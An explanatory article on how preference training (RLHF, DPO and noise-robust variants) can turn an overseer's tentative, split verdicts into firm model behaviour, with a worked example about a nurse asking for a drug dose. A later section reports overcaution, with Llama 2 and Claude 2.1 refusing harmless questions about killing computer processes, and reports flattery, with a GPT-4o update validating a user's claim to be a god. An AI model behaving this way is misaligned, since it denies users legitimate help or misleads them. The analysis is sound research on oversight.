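# Locking in an overseer's provisional judgments through training on early feedback

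## How an overseer's judgment becomes a training signal

Developers of AI assistants shape a model's behaviour largely by judging its answers. People mark which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the model to give more answers like those. The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgments are used in this training. In practice, the overseer is a mix of a company's researchers, the instructions they write, and the raters they hire to apply them. AI models now do some of the rating too, though outsiders don't know how much.

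Overseers often have to judge before they have made up their minds. For example, a sensible team might change its view from one year to the next on whether an assistant should give a drug dose to a stranger who claims to be a nurse. A *provisional judgment* is a verdict that the overseer gives while expecting that more thought or evidence may change it. Training on a provisional judgment may leave the model with a settled disposition that takes extra effort to undo. *Lock-in* is that extra effort. How much lock-in there is, if any, depends on how the verdict is turned into a change in the model.

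### From a text predictor to an assistant

A language model starts out as a *base model*, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection drawn mostly from the web. It treats any text it is given, including a question, as a document to continue. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on training with human feedback, compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention a governor, a senator, an executive order and the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences that named Bush and gave his dates in office. The difference comes from *post-training*, which covers everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant.

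The classic post-training method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the base model, GPT-3, to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. For each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an example answer, training raises the probability that the model will produce that token, given the prompt and the answer so far.

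The overseer's judgment already enters here, through what the contractors chose to write. But a demonstration records one answer and nothing about the alternatives, so a writer who was torn between two answers leaves the same kind of record as one who was certain.

### Collecting comparisons

In the next step of the recipe, people compare answers that the model has written. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, the main reason is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons also proved more practical than numerical scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first applications of the method to language models, that people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests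 on synthetic tasks. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

The dataset leaves out much of what a rater thinks. Some interfaces let raters grade how much better one answer is than the other, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that teams that collected such grades still reduced them to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. The winner is also only better than the answer it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

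Raters also disagree, only partly because of carelessness. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers themselves agreed about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where random guessing would give 25%. They attributed this to the task, because many comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, even for people who understood the criteria in the same way and were trying to be consistent.

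In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the wording of instructions to raters as a second layer of arbitrary choice, on top of the choice of raters, and knew of no public research into its effects. The instructions for InstructGPT, for example, changed between training and evaluation. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted when a user's request was potentially harmful. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first, because doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions that they left to future work. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was "what we really care about". One of the field's founding datasets therefore recorded judgments made by a standard that its creators did not regard as final.

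### The reward model

Training requires scores for far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the score.

To get from numbers to preferences, most teams use the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

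$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. A gap of 1 in favour of $y_1$ means that 73% of raters pick it, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds of preference, so a split of 90 to 10 corresponds to a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the predictions.

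Developers fit the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

This formula is popular, but it is not obvious why it should suit language models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that it was made for matching players in games, whereas most answers in preference data are compared with very few others. They supply some of the missing theory, including a result on how quickly such reward models converge. Another simplification matters more for an undecided overseer. The standard formal account, as Casper and colleagues describe it, assumes a single human whose desires are consistent with some reward function.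 Raters who disagree with each other, or a team that changes its mind over several months, don't meet this assumption, but the method still fits a single function to all their verdicts.

A reward model can predict labelers' preferences fairly well. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested picked the preferred answer 72% of the time for labelers whose comparisons were used in training and 70% of the time for other labelers, close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. This is evidence that the reward model captures this group's preferences at the time they were asked. Ouyang and colleagues limited their claim accordingly, describing InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

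### Optimizing against the reward, with a penalty

*Preference optimization* is the step that changes the assistant itself. In the classic version, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers would get poor results if they optimized only the score, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what the raters saw. An optimizer can find odd text that scores well without being good. Ziegler and colleagues expected unconstrained training on their reward for positive sentiment to produce incoherent passages. When they let the model move further from its starting point, its reward rose and its writing became less natural.

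The usual remedy is to penalize the model for departing from a *reference model*, which for InstructGPT was the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the new model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference model's probability. Training then looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

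The first term is the average reward of the new model's answers. The second is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. The penalty is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the new model increasingly favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts against the reward.

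This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in full, is short:

1. The objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$.
2. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move inside the other logarithm, which gives the average of $\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)}$.
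3. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Call its sum over all possible answers $Z(x)$ and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution, $\pi^*$.
4. The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on $\pi$ at all. The first part reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

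So the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of reward over $\beta$. For any two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels, so the new odds between them are the reference model's odds multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward gap}/\beta)$.

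Under this rule, a smaller $\beta$ makes training favour the better answer more strongly. If the reward gap is 1, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by about 2.7, a moderate shift. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is about 7.4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, so for most purposes the model always gives the better answer. A very large $\beta$ barely changes the reference model. The developer chooses $\beta$ without input from the raters, whose verdicts are the same in every case.

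The formula describes the best of all conceivable models. A real network after a finite amount of training only approaches it, and training on one prompt will also change its responses to others. Developers can't skip the training and compute the answer directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text and takes a lot of compute even to estimate.

### DPO: the same target without a separate reward model

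Rafailov and colleagues found a way around $Z(x)$. Their method, *direct preference optimization* or DPO, starts from the closed-form solution and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it drops out, and the probability that raters prefer $y_1$ becomes

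$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

Developers can substitute the assistant they are training for $\pi^*$ in this expression and fit it directly to the comparisons, without a second network. The loss is the same kind they would have used for a reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

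The RLHF Book stresses that DPO still learns a reward model at its core. An answer's implicit score is the amount by which the assistant has raised or lowered the answer's probability relative to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that the KL penalty also remains, through the reference model's place in the loss.

In the ideal case, where the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are plentiful, DPO and classic RLHF aim at the same $\pi^*$. They differ in practice because reinforcement learning keeps scoring new answers from the model as it changes, while basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Lambert treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimizers in a process that now runs over many rounds. Recent post-training also relies heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. But questions like whether an assistant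 should trust a stranger's account of her job can't be checked this way, so the signal for them still has to come from somebody's judgment.

### A running example

This is an invented example with simple numbers. A user who says she is a nurse asks an assistant for the dose of a drug. Real models can refuse or answer in many ways, but this example treats all refusals as one response and all answers that give the dose as the other. The base model gives each response half the time.

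In the first round of feedback, the developer shows both responses to 100 raters, and 60 of them prefer the refusal. The developer trains the model on that result. A year later, the developer shows the same pair to 100 raters again, and 60 prefer the answer. In Bradley-Terry terms, the reward gap has shifted from about 0.41 in favour of refusing to about 0.41 in favour of answering.

Both majorities look defensible. The user may be lying and the drug may be dangerous, but she may also be who she says she is and have a patient waiting. In both years 40 of the 100 raters dissented, and a careful overseer would have called the first verdict provisional at the time.

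Does the developer need more comparisons, more training or a stronger push to reach the revised behaviour than if the first round had never happened? And which training choices change the answer? The developer must choose how to record a split of 60 to 40, how large to set $\beta$, which model to use as the reference, what to do with last year's labels, whether to start again from the base model or continue from last year's assistant, and whether to train on such a thin majority at all.

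## What makes a judgment provisional

A useful test of whether a judgment is provisional is whether the same overseer would change it on reflection, with more time, the relevant facts and some similar cases to compare. This is more useful than asking whether she expects that she may change it, because that expectation can be wrong. An overseer may doubt a verdict for years and never change it, or feel certain and reverse it within a month. Her doubt is still some evidence of what she would decide on reflection, and it is easy to collect. But if she reverses a verdict after the developer has trained on it, the developer has the same training to undo however confident she was.

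### Four sources of doubt

An overseer could be undecided about the nurse's request for a drug dose for different reasons. She may lack facts, such as how many people who claim to be nurses are lying, or whether the dose is printed on the leaflet in the box. She could have a settled standard (say, refuse if the answer would help a liar do serious harm) and still not know whether it rules out this request. Research could resolve her uncertainty without anyone rethinking the standard.

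She may instead have criteria that she hasn't fully worked out. She agrees that the assistant should help professionals, but hasn't decided whether a user's claim to be one is enough, or whether it helps if the user writes like someone who works on a ward. She has to build the rule, usually by trying it on examples, because statistics on how often users lie won't settle these questions.

Her values may instead be unsettled. She knows the facts and can state the criteria, but she is torn over how to weigh access to information against protection from harm. InstructGPT's change of priorities between training and evaluation may partly reflect this kind of doubt.

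Finally, a judgment may be provisional because it concerns a case nobody considered. Suppose the developer wrote its guidelines with hospital nurses in mind, and the user is a veterinary nurse asking about a dog. A rater can still apply the guideline and reach a verdict, and she may feel sure of it because nothing has prompted her to doubt it. An overseer can expect some of her own verdicts to be wrong for this reason without knowing which ones.

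Real cases mix these sources, but separating them is useful because each requires different work. For example, collecting more facts about drugs won't do much to help an overseer who is torn between two values.

### Slips and standing disagreements

Labels also vary for reasons unrelated to provisional judgment. Suppose a rater prefers the refusal but clicks on the other response by mistake. This is a labelling error, because she would say the label was wrong even by the standard and the facts she had when she gave it. She would still seem to pass the test of reflection, because she would change the label if shown the pair again.

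Another rater, by contrast, honestly prefers the refusal at first. After working through ten similar requests, she notices that she would tell the same dose to a user who claimed to be a patient's daughter, so she changes her verdict on the nurse. Her first label was provisional because it accurately recorded what she thought at the time. The test therefore needs a follow-up question about why the verdict changed.

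Two people can give conflicting labels without either one's judgment being provisional. Suppose one pharmacist thinks that adults should get drug information when they ask for it, and another thinks that a chatbot shouldn't give doses to strangers. Each hears the other's case, thinks about it for a month and repeats the original verdict. Neither pharmacist's judgment is provisional, but the company that employs them may still hold a provisional view if it hasn't decided how to combine their judgments.

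Inconsistent labels can come from unfinished criteria rather than careless workers. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that when guidelines are incomplete or ambiguous, people interpret a category differently and label it inconsistently. They argue that screening out poor workers doesn't solve this problem and can lead developers to reject honest work.

### How often people disagree with themselves

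Researchers can check whether labels are stable by asking the same people the same questions again, but they rarely do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

They then ran their own test, in which American crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and labelled them again two weeks later. Two of the tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two were more linguistic, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. The 16 people who finished everything gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The average was lowest for sentiment, at 69.2%, and no individual did better than 81.5%. Two different people agreed 66.7% of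 the time, only a little less often than people agreed with their own earlier labels.

These figures probably overstate how unstable ordinary labels are, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But such items are a reasonable comparison for an overseer's doubtful cases. Two older studies they review also found that consistency fell as the interval between labels grew, over a few days in one and up to a month in the other.

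Raters who contradict their earlier labels haven't necessarily changed their minds. On the two-way question of whether a text is offensive, raters agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time. If slips alone explained that figure, each rater would have to choose the wrong label about 15% of the time in each session, which seems high for workers whom the researchers had selected for perfect approval records. But raters who were sure about half the texts and had no view on the rest, so labelled those at random, would agree with themselves 75% of the time without changing their minds about any text.

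Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify why labels vary by measuring how often people agree with each other and how often they agree with their own earlier labels. If people disagree with each other but each stays consistent, the item is probably subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or too hard. The researchers thought people would rarely agree with each other but not with their past selves, and that this might reflect systematic errors or a shift in a whole society's values, such as the one that followed #MeToo. However, when two postdoctoral researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories had no significant relationship to the agreement rates. The two also agreed poorly with each other, and for one task hardly better than chance. So developers can't yet use agreement rates alone to determine why a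 label is in doubt.

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term *concept evolution* for changes in a person's idea of a category, such as spam or travel websites, that can make her labels inconsistent. In a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They were 81.7% consistent on average, so they changed about 37 labels each. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. For six of the nine, a chi-square test of symmetry was significant, which suggests that their labels shifted more in one direction than the other.

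A test of symmetry compares how many pages moved into a category between sessions with how many moved out. If people slip or guess in the same way in both sessions, the two numbers should be about equal. A significant result means that the difference is larger than chance would explain, as it would be if someone had come to understand the category more broadly or more narrowly. This is better evidence of a changed standard than the consistency rate, though it doesn't show why the standard changed.

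In the running example, suppose the same 100 people rated the nurse's request in both years and 26 of them switched, roughly the rate for offensive texts. If the switches were random, about 13 people would move each way and the split would stay near 60 to 40. To reach 40 to 60, 23 people would have to move towards answering and only 3 towards refusing. Random switching would produce an imbalance that large less than once in 10,000 tries. But if the developer hired new raters for the second year, the split could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

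Labelling texts is not quite the same as making a considered moral choice. The closest evidence comes from the offensiveness task and an earlier study of hate speech, cited by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which self-agreement was 74.5%. Moral content doesn't seem to have made the labels unstable, since people were less consistent about sentiment than about offence. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) find that training on human feedback often rests on the assumption that preferences are stable. They cite psychological research which found that preferences are unstable and that the order of questions influences ratings, but they also note that researchers consider a person's values fairly stable. Both can be true, because a rater can keep the same values for years and still change her verdict on the nurse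 if she hadn't worked out what those values imply for a case like this.

### Criteria that change during the judging

People can also revise their standards within a single session. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The user picks criteria and grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those grades.

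Nine people who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They received outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had been told to extract and describe up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, but not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, began by failing any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign and listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to rethink what the ban on hashtags was for. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades.

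Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. The example involves two of the four sources of doubt, an unfinished criterion (the proper-noun rule) and a case nobody had considered ("Nike" without its hash sign).

Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two would have settled the participants' criteria. The participants had adapted their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, so new outputs should bring new changes. A developer gets new outputs whenever it replaces the model or edits the prompt. The researchers compare this with courts of law, where criteria never fully settle because new cases keep arriving.

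This is a good argument that surprises will never stop completely, but a weaker one that they will keep coming at the same rate, since a grader may well learn less from the thousandth tweet than from the tenth. A study of nine people with less than an hour each can't settle that, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had little time to iterate. An overseer deciding whether to train now needs to know how quickly her criteria are changing, because a standard that shifts slightly once a year may be settled enough to train on.

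A later study separated what people want before they see any output from what they want afterwards. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease. For each scenario, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about fifteen minutes reading answers from three language models and revising or adding to their criteria.

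The second stage produced about as many criteria as the first. Some of the new criteria responded to mistakes, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a model had recommended them. Others seemed to copy features of the answers. When one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Before seeing any output, the dietitians had written no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards they averaged 1.4 criteria about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. The criteria of experts and lay users also became more alike, as both groups picked up on features of the same answers.

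Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the specific outputs. They compare the second possibility to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on anything new. Their design can't distinguish the two, because everyone saw the same three answers to each scenario and no group spent the extra fifteen minutes only thinking. A follow-up could show different answers to different experts. New criteria that matched the answers each expert saw would point to a reaction, but if experts who saw different answers converged on the same new criteria, they would more likely have discovered something about the task.

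### When a changed verdict is a better one

None of these studies shows that the later standard was better. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized that it was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard to one the model could meet, and the reported behaviour is consistent with both explanations.

A verdict can change without improving. A tired rater may stop checking. Raters who have spent a year seeing assistants give out doses may stop noticing the risk, even though it hasn't changed. Raters may also come to prefer the model's own style. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-written answers as credible. The study shows that an overseer's later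 judgments can be worse than her earlier ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue or repetition, because the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds.

A judgment that stays the same isn't necessarily sound either. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A developer that rewarded raters for self-consistency would get more grades like these, which would make the raters' judgments look more settled than they were.

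The best sign that a revision is an improvement is probably a reason that the overseer would have accepted before she changed her mind. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling was most likely applying something she already believed about diets, and the model's answer only reminded her to write it down. If she had been asked about carb cycling in the first stage, she would presumably have ruled it out then. A rater who can say only that the answers now look fine to her has no reason of this kind.

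A good revision should also hold up under changes that shouldn't matter. The overseer can judge the pair again when she is rested, with the answers in the opposite order and reworded in a plainer style. This should show whether her new verdict depends on the polish of one model's prose. She can also apply the new standard to cases that played no part in the change. A rule about hashtags is more likely to be an improvement if it handles the next fifty tweets without further exceptions, rather than making sense only for the tweet that prompted it. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output and then review outputs slowly, marking errors and omissions. Most preference training relies on almost the opposite, a quick choice between two finished answers.

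These checks work best when the doubt was about facts or criteria, because a new fact is either true or false and an overseer can test a criterion on further cases. If she has instead come to give more weight to a nurse's access to information and less to the risk of misuse, the checks can show that she changed her mind carefully and for reasons she endorses, but not that the new balance is correct. Someone with the old values could also pass every check.

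In the running example, suppose the raters came to favor answering because they learned that the dose is printed in every box of the drug, so refusing protects nobody. The second verdict is then better than the first, and most of the first year's majority would probably agree. If the raters had instead just grown used to assistants that answer, the developer would have little reason to prefer the second year's labels to the first year's.

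## How a tentative verdict becomes a firm behaviour

In the nurse example, 60 of 100 raters preferred the refusal, but an assistant trained on their verdict may refuse almost every time. Some of the doubt can disappear when the developer turns the votes into a label, and more can disappear when training turns the label into answer probabilities. The network then applies what it learned to requests that nobody judged.

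### Recording only the winner

Suppose the developer keeps only the majority verdict, so the dataset has a single entry for this pair, with the refusal as the winner. Widening the reward gap in favour of the refusal always improves the reward model's fit to that entry, and no finite gap makes the fit perfect. A gap of 5 predicts that 99.3% of raters prefer the refusal, and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%.

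Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, in the closed-form optimum, an infinite reward gap gives infinite odds of refusing. The ideal model would therefore never give the dose, however strong the KL penalty.

This can happen without a majority vote. If the developer shows each pair to one rater, every pair looks unanimous. Even with three raters drawn from a population that splits 60 to 40, all three will agree 28% of the time, and nearly a quarter of those agreements will be on the minority view.

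Real training stops long before the fitted gap becomes infinite. The network also tends to treat similar prompts alike, so if the dataset contains hundreds of requests from self-described nurses, each judged by a different rater, the fitted gap may be close to the true split among raters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that classic RLHF has some further protection because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits the data. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

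A toy example shows the problem in DPO. A model chose among three actions, and the dataset compared each pair of actions once. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the action that won both its comparisons, at every penalty strength tested. The example has no similar prompts to average over, so it shows the tendency of the loss more than the size of the effect in a language model.

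The developer can avoid this step by keeping all the votes. It can train on 100 separate comparisons, 60 favouring the refusal and 40 favouring the answer, or on a *soft label* of 0.6, which records the share of votes for the refusal in a single entry. The two methods are equivalent on average, and both give a fitted reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

### Amplifying an exact label

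Even if the reward model has learned that gap exactly, the assistant can end up far more decided than the raters. Training multiplies the base model's even odds by exp(gap/β), so the odds of refusing become

$$e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, the odds of refusal are 1.5 to 1 and the assistant refuses 60% of the time, the same rate as the raters. With β = 0.5, it refuses 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and it refuses 98.3% of the time.

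A slight preference can become a firm behaviour without anyone making a mistake. If refusing scores slightly higher than answering, the model gains a little every time it refuses, and only the penalty keeps it from always refusing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without any penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to make the ideal model give the majority's answer every time. They call the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores minority preferences, *preference collapse*. In one of their examples, where the penalty's weight is β = 0.1, more than 70% of raters prefer a response and the trained model gives it over 99% of the time.

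A larger β doesn't reliably fix this, because it brings in the reference model's own tendencies. If the base model had refused 80% of the time, training with β = 1 would multiply its 4 to 1 odds of refusing by 1.5, and the assistant would refuse 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Meta's Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text grows. A model can strongly prefer one exact wording without strongly preferring to refuse, so the problem is smaller for a choice like the nurse's than these findings suggest. But they still make it unlikely that β = 1 would reproduce a 60 to 40 split in a real model.

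The split in the model's probabilities can also disappear when the developer deploys the assistant. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable next token, so a model that favours refusing by 60 to 40 will refuse every time.

### Spreading to cases nobody judged

The raters judged only the nurse's question, but training on their verdict changes weights that the network also uses when a carer, a pharmacy student or a novelist asks something similar. In classic RLHF, the reward model also scores answers to prompts that no rater saw.

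Suppose a pharmacy student asks for the same dose, and 80 of 100 raters would have wanted the assistant to answer her, had they been asked. If the reward model scores her request like the nurse's, it will assign the same gap of 0.405 in favour of refusing. With β = 0.1, the assistant will then refuse her 98.3% of the time. A soft label can't prevent this because there were no votes on her case to record.

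The RLHF Book describes a well-known example of excessive refusal. Meta's Llama 2 chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, and told the user that it was unethical to harm processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 also refused a question about killing Python processes on a server. The models seem to have extended a verdict about violence to any request that used violent words, though presumably no overseer had decided that programs deserve protection.

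Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, because the instructions a company adds at deployment and the guidelines teams used to choose their data also contributed to the refusals. He also says such refusals have become less common as developers have narrowed the set of harms they guard against. The examples therefore show how broadly a model can apply a verdict, but they may not be typical.

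A case from April 2025 suggests that the problem isn't limited to refusals. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it validate nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this powerful. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's metrics. If people had rewarded agreeable answers in ordinary conversations, this could be another case of a model applying a verdict too broadly, but several things went wrong with the update and it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

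### Softening and correcting the labels

Several modified losses limit how far training moves a model on doubtful labels. They are easiest to compare through a single quantity. Let $y_1$ be the refusal and $y_2$ the answer with the dose, and let

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The quantity $m$ is how far training has moved the log odds of refusing. When the overseer prefers the refusal, the ordinary DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows.

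*Label smoothing*, also known as conservative DPO, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite verdict:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

Here ε is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. The loss now has a minimum where $\sigma(\beta m) = 1-\varepsilon$, so training no longer increases m indefinitely. With the majority label alone and ε = 0.4, the target equals the soft label of 0.6. But a developer that uses one value of ε for a whole dataset is likely to choose a smaller one. With ε = 0.1 the target is 0.9, and at β = 0.1 the model refuses almost every time.

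Even when ε is exactly right, smoothing corrects only the reward gap. The log odds still move by 0.405/β, so at β = 0.1 the assistant refuses 98.3% of the time.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take almost the opposite approach. They assume that each pair has a correct label, that some known fraction ε of labels were flipped at random, and that the developer wants to recover what it would have learned without the flips. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary DPO loss, their corrected version is

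$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

*Robust DPO* subtracts the loss for the opposite verdict, whereas smoothing adds it. Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The subtraction also makes robust DPO push the model harder toward each recorded label than ordinary DPO does.

If the developer keeps all 100 votes and assumes that 10% were slips, the correction raises the estimated support for refusing from 60% to 62.5%. At β = 0.1, the assistant refuses 99.4% of the time. If the developer decides that all 40 dissenting votes were noise and sets ε to 0.4, the estimate becomes 100%, and training has no stopping point. When the overseer is undecided, correcting the votes is worse than leaving them as they are, because the correction treats her doubt as an error and removes it.

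The correction works well when the labels really are wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues took correct labels from a sentiment classifier, flipped 40% of them, and trained GPT-2 large, a small and old language model, to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On a dialogue dataset with ε set to 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

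The film-review test favours decisive models because every pair had one right answer and the researchers discarded pairs with close scores. A method that left the model uncertain would do badly on it even if uncertainty were appropriate for contested questions, so smoothing's low score is no evidence against using it on the nurse's request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, and notes that the formula breaks down at 50%, where labels carry no information. But a noise rate measures how often raters make mistakes, and nobody can estimate it from a split vote without first deciding which raters were mistaken.

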